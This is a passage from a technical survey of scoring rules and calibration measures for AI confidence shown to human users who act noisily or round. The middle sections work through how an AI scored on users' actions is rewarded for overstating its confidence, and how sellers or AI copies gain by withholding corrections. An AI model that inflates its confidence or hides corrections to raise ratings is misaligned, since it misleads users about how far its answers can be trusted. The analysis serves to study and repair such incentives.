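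S(r, θ) = G(r) + G′(r)(θ − r), with θ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

An honest report selects the tangent at p, which touches the curve there. Any other tangent lies on or below the curve at p, and the gap is the expected loss from misreporting.

### V-shaped scores as building blocks

The simplest decision problem has two actions and one threshold. If accepting earns θ − c and rejecting earns 0, an ideal user accepts when the reported probability is above c. The curve G is flat up to c and then rises. Subtracting a suitable straight line turns G into a V with its point at c without changing the AI's incentives, so Hu and Wu call such scores V-shaped.

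More complicated problems are sums of these. Without checking, the running example is five copies of the two-action problem with c = 0.8. With checking, its curve is

G(p) = max(0, p − 0.3, 5p − 4) = max(0, p − 0.3) + 4 max(0, p − 0.925).

A user who can accept, check or reject therefore produces the same score as the sum of the scores from five two-action problems, one with threshold 0.3 and four with threshold 0.925.

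Any reasonably well-behaved proper score for a yes-or-no event can be built this way, possibly from infinitely many thresholds. The weight on threshold c is the second derivative G″(c), which measures how sharply the curve bends there. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Mark Schervish generalised in 1989.

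| Score | Weight on each threshold c |
|---|---|
| Payoff, accept or reject | All at 0.8 |
| Payoff, accept, check or reject | 0.3 and 0.925, in the ratio 1 to 4 |
| Brier | Equal everywhere |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)), highest near 0 and 1 |

The Brier row takes one integral to verify. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a report of r makes everyone with a threshold below r accept, and their total payoff is

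∫₀^r (θ − c) dc = θr − r²/2 = θ/2 − (r − θ)²/2.

The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is minus half the Brier penalty. A good Brier score therefore means the AI is useful to a population of ideal users whose thresholds are spread evenly. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.99 as on one of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this relation numerically in a betting game. For one way of combining forecasts, the shortfall from the best possible result was 0.0891 bits per round, whether computed from the bets or by adding the weighted losses at every threshold.

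A score is strictly proper if it puts positive weight on almost every threshold, because any misreport then misleads some user. Even strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, and none is obviously the right one. The choice depends on which users' decisions the evaluator cares about. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that representing a score as a weighting of thresholds assumes that all users set their thresholds optimally for their own costs.

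### What goes wrong with a noisy user

The calculations for noisy and rounding users below apply these results to the running example and do not come from a published source.

Take the user without the option to check, and let them follow logit response, so that better actions are only more likely. The chance that they accept an answer reported at r is

q(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(5r − 4))),

and the AI's expected score is q(r) × (5p − 4). At precision β = 1 this gives:

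| True probability | Report | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 (honest) | 62% | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73% | 0.366 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (honest) | 38% | −0.189 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2% | −0.009 |

Since the AI cannot change 5p − 4, it should make acceptance as likely as possible when p is above 0.8 and as unlikely as possible when p is below it. Its best report is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An AI trained on this payoff would learn to express certainty about answers that are 81% likely to be right.

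The incentive to misreport shrinks as users become more precise. Misreporting can gain at most what an honest report loses through the user's mistakes, which is |5p − 4| times the chance that the user makes the wrong choice. This product never exceeds 0.28/β, so at precision β = 20 an AI gains less than 0.014 per answer by misreporting.

The user also benefits from the exaggeration in the table, because the score is their own payoff. The inflated figure compensates for their noise, but only for users with these payoffs. If another equally noisy user loses 40 from accepting a wrong answer, an honest report of 0.9 gives them an average payoff of −0.13, because they nearly always reject. A report of 1 gives them −2.27.

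When the user can also check answers, it is harder to predict whether an AI will score higher by overstating or understating its confidence. At precision 1, an AI that is 90% sure still scores slightly higher by claiming certainty. At precision 5, it scores 0.545 if it reports 90% and 0.553 if it reports 84%, because the lower figure raises the share of answers that the user checks from 60% to 80%. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from an AI's underconfidence that its training rewarded honesty.

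### Repairing the score with entropy

A logit user is not maximising their expected payoff, but they are maximising something else, and this is enough to restore properness. Imagine that the user chooses a set of probabilities q(a) instead of a single action, and that the payoff from this choice is

ũ(q, θ) = Σ_a q(a) u(a, θ) + H(q)/β, where H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) ln q(a).

H is the entropy of the user's choice. With two actions it is 0 if the user is certain to take one of them and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if both are equally likely. To find the best q for someone who believes r, maximise the expected value of ũ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must not change the total, so

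U(a | r) − (ln q(a) + 1)/β

must be the same for every action. Solving for q(a) gives probabilities proportional to exp(β U(a | r)), which is the logit formula. The noisy user is therefore an ideal user of this enlarged decision problem, and Chen and Waggoner's theorem makes ũ a proper score.

In the example at precision 1, an AI that is 90% sure now expects 0.974 from honesty and 0.948 from claiming certainty. One that is 70% sure expects 0.474 from honesty and 0.081 from reporting 0. In general, a false report r loses

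(1/β) Σ_a q_r(a) ln[q_r(a)/q_p(a)],

where q_r and q_p are the user's choice probabilities after the false and the honest report. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the two reports lead to the same choice probabilities. Every change in r changes the chance of acceptance in the example, so the repaired score is strictly proper. The ideal user's payoff was not.

The meaning of the entropy term depends on why the user's choices vary. They might vary for good reasons that the evaluator can't see. Suppose the "noisy user" is a crowd of ideal users, some of whom need an answer urgently while others have more to lose. If their acceptance thresholds follow a logistic distribution centred on 0.8 with a scale of 0.2, 62% of them accept an answer reported at 0.9, as in the table. Their average payoff, including their private reasons, is 0.974. The entropy term is then a real benefit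 that the raw payoff left out, and an AI that exaggerates leads some people to accept an answer they had good reason to reject.

If the variation comes from slips, the entropy term benefits nobody. It removes the reason to exaggerate, but the score no longer equals the user's payoff, which would be higher with the exaggerated report. The evaluator has to choose between an honest AI and the highest immediate payoff for this user. Choice data alone can't show which reading is correct, because both produce the same choices.

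A further difficulty is that the evaluator has to know β. If the evaluator uses an estimate β̂ in the entropy term, the AI's best report satisfies

5r − 4 = (β̂/β)(5p − 4),

as long as this gives a probability. An evaluator who thinks the user is twice as precise as they really are will lead an AI that is 90% sure to report 100%. One who thinks the user is half as precise will lead it to report 85%. If users have unequal default probabilities, as in Evans and Prokopenko's version of the logit formula, entropy is also the wrong term. The evaluator should instead subtract the information cost of moving away from those defaults.

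When the AI reports a probability, the evaluator can avoid all this by ignoring what the real user did and computing what an ideal user would have earned from the report. That score is proper for any β. But the evaluator can't compute it for a free-form explanation, which has no obvious best response, and it doesn't measure whether real people can use the report.

### Rounding limits the gain from misreporting

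A user who rounds the report before acting on it also breaks exact properness, but the damage has a simple limit. Suppose the rounded figure s is always within w of the report. Whatever the AI says, it cannot expect more than G(p). If it honestly reports p, the user acts on s, and the AI gets the height at p of the tangent drawn at s. The most it can gain by misreporting is therefore

G(p) − G(s) − G′(s)(p − s) ≤ [G′(p) − G′(s)](p − s) ≤ w × |G′(p) − G′(s)|.

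The left-hand side is Hu and Wu's formula for the loss from acting on the wrong probability. The first inequality holds because the tangent at p lies on or below the curve at s, and the second follows from the limit on rounding. In the running example with checking, the slope of G is 0 where the user rejects, 1 where they check and 5 where they accept, so the gain is at most 5w.

For example, suppose the user rounds down to tenths and the AI is 99% sure. If the AI reports this honestly, the user rounds it to 90% and checks the answer, and the AI scores 0.69. If the AI says 100%, the user accepts the answer and the AI scores 0.95, a gain of 0.26. The bound for this case is 0.4, which is the change in slope (4) times the rounding width (0.1). With rounding to hundredths, the bound is 0.04. Designers could use this by asking users to round more finely near the thresholds that matter, though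 people may not follow such instructions exactly.

### An experiment with inflated confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating an AI's confidence helps real people. Participants answered two-option questions by placing a pointer on a scale, where its position showed both their answer and their confidence. They then saw the AI's advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer. The four tasks, each with 32 questions, were to identify the period of a painting, identify the American city in a photograph, judge whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and use census data to judge whether a person's income was high or low.

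The advice was the average of earlier participants' unaided answers, not the output of a machine-learning model. It was right about 80% of the time, roughly calibrated, and generally less confident on hard questions. Participants knew its overall accuracy but got no feedback on individual answers.

In the first round of data, people changed their response about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split their model of the user into two stages. An activation model predicts whether the person will move the pointer, and an integration model predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both are small neural networks that use the person's confidence, the confidence attached to the advice, whether the person and the advice agree, and personal details such as age and education. On new participants, the integration model explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer.

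The researchers then searched for the way of restating the advice's confidence that would most improve the simulated users' final answers. They could stretch the confidence and impose a minimum, but they could not change which answer the advice favoured. The best version raised confidence sharply as soon as the advice leaned either way. In simulation, it increased final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

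New participants, 50 per task, saw either the original or the inflated advice. The inflated advice improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. In a repeat with British participants, inflating the advice raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings but only 1.7 for cities.

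A smaller follow-up on paintings suggests why it worked. About 25 people in each group saw the original advice, the inflated advice, or advice with the same high confidence on every question. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the inflated advice and 29.1 with the uniform advice. Differences in stated confidence between questions apparently added little. Inflating the confidence seems to have helped by persuading people to follow advice that was much better than their own judgement, since participants in the first round had identified only 64% of the paintings correctly by themselves.

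This fits the noisy user above, for whom the best report is always extreme. But it also fits a user without noise who underrates the advice, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Does inflated confidence mislead people?

The obvious objection is that the AI is telling people something false. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead users, but reply that they are not proposing the method for practical use and aim to show why designers should model the people who use an AI. They also compare the inflated figure to a nudge that helps people understand what a probability of 0.7 implies. However, they also argue in their discussion that the method could be deployed if the model of human behaviour were accurate enough.

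I think the nudge defence is weak unless the user knows about the nudge. Someone who takes a stated 95% literally may use it for a different decision, or pass it on to a colleague with more at stake. The experiment also tested a favourable case, since the advice was usually better than the participants' own judgement and nobody had a chance to learn that its confidence was inflated.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence. They asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. Participants who saw an overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same as in the group that saw better-calibrated confidence. In a fitted model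 of their learning, they treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65% at the start and about 13% by the end.

The effects of exaggeration may therefore not last. An AI tuned to trusting users will eventually face users who discount what it says. If it reports every answer above 80% as certain, those users can't tell an 81% answer from a 99% one, which matters to anyone who could check the answer. But participants learned under easy conditions. Feedback was immediate, they had nothing else to consider, and the confidence figures were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time. Even so, 44% of those who saw a reversed scale, on which high confidence meant a wrong answer, had not adapted by the end. Users who rarely find out whether an answer was right might take much longer to notice exaggeration.

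In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's displayed probabilities to offset a distortion described by prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. The theory holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the parameter that Nizri and colleagues used, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79%, and a system would have to state 97% for them to treat it as 90%. The adjustment was an approximate inverse of this distortion. It overshoots near the top, where it turns 90% into 99.8%, so in practice the treatment resembles Vodrahalli and colleagues' inflation.

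They tested it with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast and 175 people deciding whether to approve loans. Calibration alone made little difference to the correlation between predictions and decisions. Adding the correction raised it significantly in both tasks, while people's stated trust in the system stayed the same. Following the system more closely is not necessarily an improvement. The rain task, for example, assigned no payoff to cancelling or going ahead, so it can't show whether the correction led to better choices.

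An AI's stated confidence may matter less when the AI also explains its answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions together with AI systems, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether someone switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI scored on what users do could therefore learn to write longer explanations instead of overstating its confidence, and correcting the stated confidence would not prevent that.

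### Honest figures can still be persuasive

An evaluator could also forbid exaggeration directly. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who chooses predictions to influence what people do. They require the predictions to be correct on average within each group of cases that leads a user to the same action. Calling answers certain when 90% of them are right fails this test. If the predictions pass, a user who takes them at face value has no swap regret, which means the user could not gain by consistently replacing one action with another. Tang and colleagues extend the method to logit users by weighting each prediction error by the probability of each action.

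This prevents false confidence, but the sender can still influence the user by withholding information. In the earlier example with badges of 95% and 55% and no option to check, a user who sees an honest display accepts half the answers and earns 0.375 on average. A sender that wants as many acceptances as possible can combine all the 95% answers with three-fifths of the 55% answers and accurately mark the whole group "80%". The user is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting this group. If they accept, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80% and their average payoff falls to zero. They have no swap regret, because the sender has removed the information they would need to do better.

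### Paying for persuasive claims

The same problem arises when the evaluator pays for information before anyone knows the truth. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer initially assigns an event a probability of 0.1, and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first acts as a persuasive claim and raises the buyer's probability to 0.4. Adding the second, which acts as a correction, lowers it to 0.2.

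If the buyer pays for the improvement they perceive straight away, the seller should withhold the correction. Under the logarithmic score, the buyer who has seen only the claim thinks it has improved their expected score by

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

The buyer who has seen both facts values them at only 0.04 by the same formula. But someone who knows both facts would expect the claim alone to make the buyer's forecast worse, because moving from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the expected score by 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2.

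The logarithmic score is still strictly proper here. If the seller were paid after the outcome was known, the expected payment would be −0.05 for disclosing the claim alone and 0.04 for disclosing both facts, so the seller would do best to disclose everything. The problem arises because the buyer's belief is used in place of the outcome after the seller has chosen what the buyer sees. Evaluators do something similar when they train an AI on people's immediate ratings of its answers, often because nobody will ever observe the outcome.

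The proposed remedy builds on the Information Bazaar, an earlier market design in which a language model reads information on the buyer's behalf before deciding whether to buy it. This lets the buyer avoid paying for worthless information, but the model may still read the persuasive claim without having the correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that deciding whether to buy a piece of information is also a decision problem, so other sellers can offer information about that purchase. The buyer's model can consult the market again about those offers, and so on down to a fixed depth. It decides on the deepest purchases first, then works back to the original decision.

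The buyer needs to keep all the information bought along the way. In the paper's example, the buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller says legumes are toxic, and another, commenting on that claim, says boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses the second fact only to judge the first and then forgets it, they can't use it to choose the best meal, which is boiled legumes. Under the recursive inspection protocol, the buyer still has that fact when making the final choice.

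Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideal buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that makes decisions using only purchased information. The buyer may still choose differently than they would if they knew everything on offer. The proof assumes that the buyer updates by Bayes' rule and can form expectations about what sellers might offer. A person, or a language model acting for one, may do neither reliably. The protocol also can't supply a correction that nobody offers.

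It also suits information that sellers already have, rather than answers that are expensive to generate. For training an AI, the paper proposes a different mechanism in which copies of the same AI take turns adding information. At the end, the evaluator uses all the information added to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, and rewards each copy accordingly. In the forecasting example, a copy that made only the persuasive claim would earn −0.05 once another copy had added the correction, and the second copy would earn 0.09. The first copy does better by supplying both facts itself and earning 0.04.

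This mechanism fails when a misleading rebuttal is easy to produce but hard to refute. Suppose a true claim would lead the evaluator to the right choice, which is worth 1 point more than the wrong one. Another copy can easily produce a convincing but misleading rebuttal, and refuting it takes effort equivalent to 100 points. The first copy then gains nothing by making the claim, and the evaluator chooses wrongly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the evaluator's loss is at most some measure of the effort needed to defend the right answer. In this example, a limit of 100 would give no protection, because only 1 point is at stake.

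## Calibration measures for users who act imprecisely

An AI with no reason to exaggerate can still misjudge its own accuracy, and a user who trusts its figures then makes worse decisions. Calibration error measures such misjudgements. The user would most like to know how much payoff they could lose by trusting the forecast. Some popular measures don't show this, and those that do can be impossible to estimate from past forecasts. Several recent solutions avoid this problem by assuming that the user responds less precisely.

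### Expected calibration error

The best-known measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the forecast and the observed frequency:

ECE = E |Pr(y = 1 | p) − p|,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2. Suppose a user gets a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. They carry it whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and they would make the same choices with corrected forecasts, so the miscalibration does not reduce their payoff.

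A user with different payoffs can lose a lot from the same forecasts. If carrying the umbrella in the rain earns only 2/3, carrying it is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 60%. This user leaves it at home on days with a 60% forecast and earns 0.20 on those days instead of 0.53, an average loss of 0.17 per day over the year.

ECE is also discontinuous. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example that translates easily to AI answers. An AI that marks every answer "75%" and gets 75% of them right has an ECE of 0. If its stated confidence drops to 74.9% on the right answers and rises to 75.1% on the wrong ones, the ECE jumps to 0.376.

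The jump reflects a real danger, because a user who accepts answers at 75% or above now accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one. If the user loses 0.75 by accepting a wrong answer and 0.25 by rejecting a right one, the average loss is 0.375, twice what it was before the change.

A smoother alternative is the distance to calibration, which Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes as the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.001, because moving every forecast back to 75% would calibrate them. The distance therefore does not reflect the user's loss, and Rossellini and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily close to zero while the loss stays large.

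### Calibration Decision Loss

Hu and Wu define a measure directly in terms of payoffs. Let a be the action that a user takes after seeing the forecast. Their swap regret is

SR = max over σ of E[u(σ(a), y) − u(a, y)],

where σ is any rule that replaces each action with another, or with itself. Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the highest swap regret that a user who best-responds to the forecast could have in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Payoffs in the running example go from −4 to 1, so the most its user can lose is five times the CDL.

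Because CDL takes the maximum over decision problems, it covers losses that a user's swap regret in a single problem can miss. When the badges read "99%" and "85%" but the true rates are 95% and 55%, a trusting user who cannot check accepts everything. This user's swap regret is 0.25, the gain from rejecting everything instead. Treating the two badges differently would gain 0.625. CDL covers this larger loss too, because it includes decision problems with a separate action for every forecast.

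CDL and ECE are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 ECE.

An ECE of 0.1 is therefore compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. Users lose little from miscalibration when ECE is low, but they may also lose little when it is high.

### A perfect forecaster that fails on every sample

An evaluator has only a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. Bairaktari and colleagues show why this is a problem for CDL. Suppose a forecaster draws a forecast p uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the event then happens with probability p. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the CDL is zero.

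Now take a record of T forecasts and a user whose action is to name a number a, with payoff 1 − (a − y)². The best response is to name the forecast. Since p can be any number in the range, no forecast occurs twice in the record. A replacement rule can then turn each forecast into the outcome that followed it, which raises the payoff to 1 every time. The regret on the record is

(1/T) Σ (p_t − y_t)² ≥ 1/9,

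because a forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 is always at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1. The typical figure is about 0.24. It stays there however long the record is, so an evaluator who computes CDL from the record would condemn a perfect forecaster.

The same example rules out every other measure of this kind. Suppose a measure is never lower than a best responder's swap regret, for any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any distribution of forecasts and outcomes. The record is such a distribution, so the measure must be at least 1/9 on it and therefore cannot approach zero on growing samples from a calibrated forecaster. In this literature's terms, no measure can be both actionable for exact best responders and testable.

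An AI with only two badges avoids this problem because a record of 1,000 answers contains about 500 with each badge, enough to estimate both true rates to within a few percentage points. The problem arises when an AI can report 87.31% on one answer and 87.32% on the next, because few answers then share the same reported value.

### Counting only sensible regrets

Rossellini and colleagues respond that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%, so a measure need not count the regret of not having done so. They propose cutoff calibration error, the largest total bias over any interval I of forecasts:

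Cutoff = max over I of |E[(y − p) · 1{p in I}]|,

where 1{p in I} is 1 if the forecast is in the interval and 0 otherwise. For a user with two actions and one threshold, and with Rossellini and colleagues' scaling of the losses, the payoff is within twice this error of the best that any increasing transformation of the forecast could achieve. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√T.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that this leaves out important kinds of miscalibration, including systematic over- and underconfidence. That seems too strong, because the umbrella forecaster is underconfident and has a cutoff error of 0.1. Correcting the forecasts from 40% to 20% and from 60% to 80% is an increasing transformation.

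The cutoff error can miss miscalibration that changes direction from one confidence figure to the next. Suppose an AI states each whole-number confidence from 81% to 90% equally often. Answers with odd figures are right ten percentage points more often than stated, and answers with even figures ten points less often. The ECE is 0.10, but the cutoff error is only 0.01, because errors at neighbouring figures cancel. A user who cannot check the answers accepts them all and averages 0.275 per answer. Rejecting those with even figures would raise the average to 0.375.

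This matters only if users could have noticed the pattern. Few people would think of rejecting answers with even-numbered confidence figures, but an AI might report "90%" whenever it has no real estimate, and an attentive user could learn to distrust that figure. A user who treats all accepted answers alike has no swap regret here, since rejecting them all would bring 0. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a result from Roth and Shi that bounds such a user's swap regret by the cutoff error times a factor that grows with the number of actions. This guarantee is fairly good when the only actions are accept, check and reject, but weak when the action is a number, such as a dose or a price.

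### Rounding and noise

The other way out, which Bairaktari and colleagues prefer, keeps every possible regret and changes how the user responds.

Binned ECE is the simplest of these measures. The evaluator rounds each forecast down to a multiple of 1/m, computes the ECE of the rounded forecasts and doubles it. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the result is an upper bound on the swap regret of a user who rounds the same way and then best-responds. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m. With T cases, each bin holds about T/m of them, so sampling adds an error of about √(m/T). The two errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), which leaves an overall error of about T^(−1/3). For 1,000 answers, this gives about ten bins and, ignoring constants, an error of about 0.1.

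For a forecast p and an outcome y, the smooth calibration error is the largest value of E[w(p)(y − p)] over all weights w between −1 and 1 that change no faster than p does. It is easy to estimate, but in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which it is tiny and a user who trusts the forecast still suffers a severe loss. They build on a result by Hartline, Wu and Yang, who showed that adding random noise to the forecast before acting prevents such losses. A suitable amount of noise is the square root of the smooth calibration error.

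In the example with 74.9% and 75.1%, this amount of noise is about three percentage points. The user then accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, and the average loss falls from 0.375 to 0.19, almost exactly the loss from an honest "75%" on every answer. Noise brings the user's loss back to that of the nearest calibrated forecast, but it doesn't let them exploit the pattern in the figures.

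The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What the user does | Regrets covered | Estimation error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Best-responds | All | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff | Best-responds | Increasing transformations only | T^(−1/2) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Adds noise | All | T^(−1/4) |
| Binned ECE | Rounds | All | T^(−1/3) |
| Soft-binned CDL | Rounds randomly | All | T^(−1/2) log T |

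### Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss

Bairaktari and colleagues introduced the measure in the last row, abbreviated SCDL, in May 2026. To compute it, the evaluator first applies the random rounding described earlier, which moves each forecast to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m. Let π_j be the share of cases that land on j/m, and q_j the frequency of the event among them. Then

SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j≤i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ],

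where (x)₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise.

Each i stands for a user whose threshold lies between i/m and (i+1)/m. The left-hand sum covers cases where the forecast was below the threshold and the true frequency was above it, and the right-hand sum covers the reverse. Errors that leave the frequency on the same side of the threshold as the forecast don't count, just as they didn't matter to the umbrella user with the 50% threshold. The measure ignores errors of up to 1/m because it measures errors from the far edge of the interval, so rounding alone never makes a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

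The evaluator then chooses m. SCDL_m rises as m doubles, while the rounding error 1/m falls. SCDL is the lowest value, over all powers of two, of whichever is larger. For the umbrella forecaster:

| m | SCDL_m | 1/m | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.063 | **0.063** |
| 32 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.072 |

The SCDL is 0.063, reached at m = 16. A user who rounds forecasts randomly to sixteenths and then best-responds has a swap regret of at most

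2 SCDL + 2/m = 0.25,

whatever their decision problem, as long as payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In general the limit is at most four times the SCDL. This is a loose guarantee. For payoffs that span five points, as in the running example, an SCDL of 0.016 still allows a loss of about 0.3 per answer, when an ideal user with the original badges earns only 0.5.

The gain over binned ECE arises because, as Hu and Wu observed, a sampling error in a bin matters to a given user only if it pushes the frequency across that user's threshold, and most bins are too far from the threshold for that. If the forecaster is calibrated, the total sampling error falls from about √(m/T) to about m/T, which allows finer rounding, with m near √T. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with the full guarantee can beat T^(−1/2). Even a forecaster who correctly says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin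 will show some regret in hindsight, because heads and tails rarely come up equally often.

If the hidden constants were equal, the logarithm would keep the new rate, T^(−1/2) log T, above T^(−1/3) until about 24 million forecasts. The constants differ, so experiments are a better guide at ordinary sample sizes.

Bairaktari and colleagues used simulated data, with logistic regression as the forecaster and estimates from 1,000 cases. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of four settings. In the setting that suited the forecaster best, its standard deviation was 0.003, against 0.011 to 0.014 for the other measures. But the measures are on different scales, and SCDL had the smallest standard deviation relative to its average in only one setting.

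The researchers also tested how well each measure tracked the swap regret of a simulated user with a threshold of 0.35. Cutoff error, binned ECE and SCDL all did well for the ordinary forecaster. When the forecasts were reversed, so that 80% became 20%, cutoff error no longer tracked the regret, SCDL tracked it moderately well, and ECE tracked it best. The simulated user did not round, which made the test harder for SCDL. Reversal is an extreme case, though, and it isn't obvious that a measure should assume users could correct for it, since many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment failed to adapt to a reversed confidence scale.

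### What logit response makes possible

So far the forecast has been one probability. An AI system might instead give a probability for each of ten possible diagnoses, and many users with different payoffs might rely on it. Roth and Shi ask how a forecaster who doesn't know those payoffs can leave every user with little swap regret, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

Full calibration is a poor approach because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with d, the number of quantities in each forecast. The average error of the best known methods shrinks like T^(−1/(2d+1)), where T is the number of forecasts made. With d = 10 and a million forecasts, this is about 0.5, ignoring constants.

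Users don't need full calibration, only forecasts that are right on average over the cases in which they take each action. When the forecast is one number, the forecasts that lead a user to take a given action always form an interval, so a forecaster can cover every possible user by removing the bias from all intervals on a fine grid. This allows users to be exact best responders. In higher dimensions there are too many possible regions, so Roth and Shi instead use a finite list of payoff functions that approximates every user's payoffs.

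If users best respond exactly, making forecasts reliable for every user on a list guarantees nothing to a user who is not on it, even one whose payoffs are nearly the same as a listed user's. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 49% and 51%, and the event happens after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast. A user who acts when the forecast is at least 49% always acts and faces no bias, because the forecasts and the outcomes both average 50%. A user who acts when the forecast is at least 50% acts only after the 51% forecasts, when the event never happens, and so is wrong every time.

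Logit response removes the jump. If two users' payoffs never differ by more than δ, their probabilities of choosing any given action differ by at most

e^(2βδ) − 1,

where β is the precision. For δ = 0.01, this is 0.11 at precision 5. At precision 100 it is above 6, which is no restriction at all on a probability.

With this smoothness, Roth and Shi get an average swap regret that shrinks like T^(−1/3), up to logarithms, for any d. The forecaster needs to know only an upper limit on the number of actions. The improvement is mostly theoretical for now. With three actions, ten quantities and payoffs that change no faster than the outcomes, the other factors in the bound multiply to about 68, before any hidden constant. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is then 0.68 after a million forecasts and 0.08 after about a billion. The running time also grows exponentially with d.

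Tang and colleagues give a similar guarantee for many users at once when the forecaster learns from a fixed data set. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) extends the approach to risk-averse users, although in general the amount of data needed grows exponentially with d.

### How the guarantee depends on precision

Tang and colleagues' bound for a logit user with |A| actions is

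swap regret ≤ 2L|A|ε + (ln|A| + 1)/β.

Here ε is the remaining bias in the forecasts, weighted by the user's choice probabilities, and L is how fast payoffs change with the outcome. Better forecasts shrink only the first term. The second term bounds the expected loss from the user's own errors in choosing an action. The probability of picking an action that is worse than the best by x or more is at most |A|e^(−βx), and integrating this bound, capped at 1, over x gives (ln|A| + 1)/β.

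For three actions, the second term is 2.1/β. In the running example, this term allows a loss of up to 0.42 at precision 5 and 0.11 at precision 20. The actual losses on an answer that is 90% likely to be right were 0.05 and 0.01, so the bound overstates the loss here.

A low precision β makes users predictable enough to cover with a finite list, but they lose more through slips. Roth and Shi balance these effects by letting β grow in proportion to √T. For three actions and 10,000 forecasts, their formula gives a β of 210. A user with this precision picks an action that is worse by 0.01 about an eighth as often as the best one, and almost never picks one that is worse by 0.05. If β stays at 5, the guarantee stops improving at 0.42, however good the forecasts become.

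### Imprecision as advice

Noise in users' actions was a problem when the AI was scored on those actions, because it rewarded exaggeration. In these theorems, a little imprecision makes guarantees possible, because a user who best-responds exactly may switch to a completely different action over a negligible difference in a forecast. Rounding and adding noise are advice that the user can choose to follow.

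Following the advice can still lower a user's payoff. The user who rounds the original badges down to tenths, and so checks everything, has no swap regret, since accepting or rejecting everything would do no better. They still earn 0.05 less than the ideal user because rounding discarded useful information, and swap regret does not count that loss.

People may also not follow the advice. SCDL's guarantee requires them to round randomly, on a grid that depends on the measured error. The interface can easily do this for them by displaying figures that it has already rounded or added noise to. The user then only has to best-respond to the displayed figures, but this still assumes an ideal user, so the limits in perception, beliefs and choice described earlier still apply.

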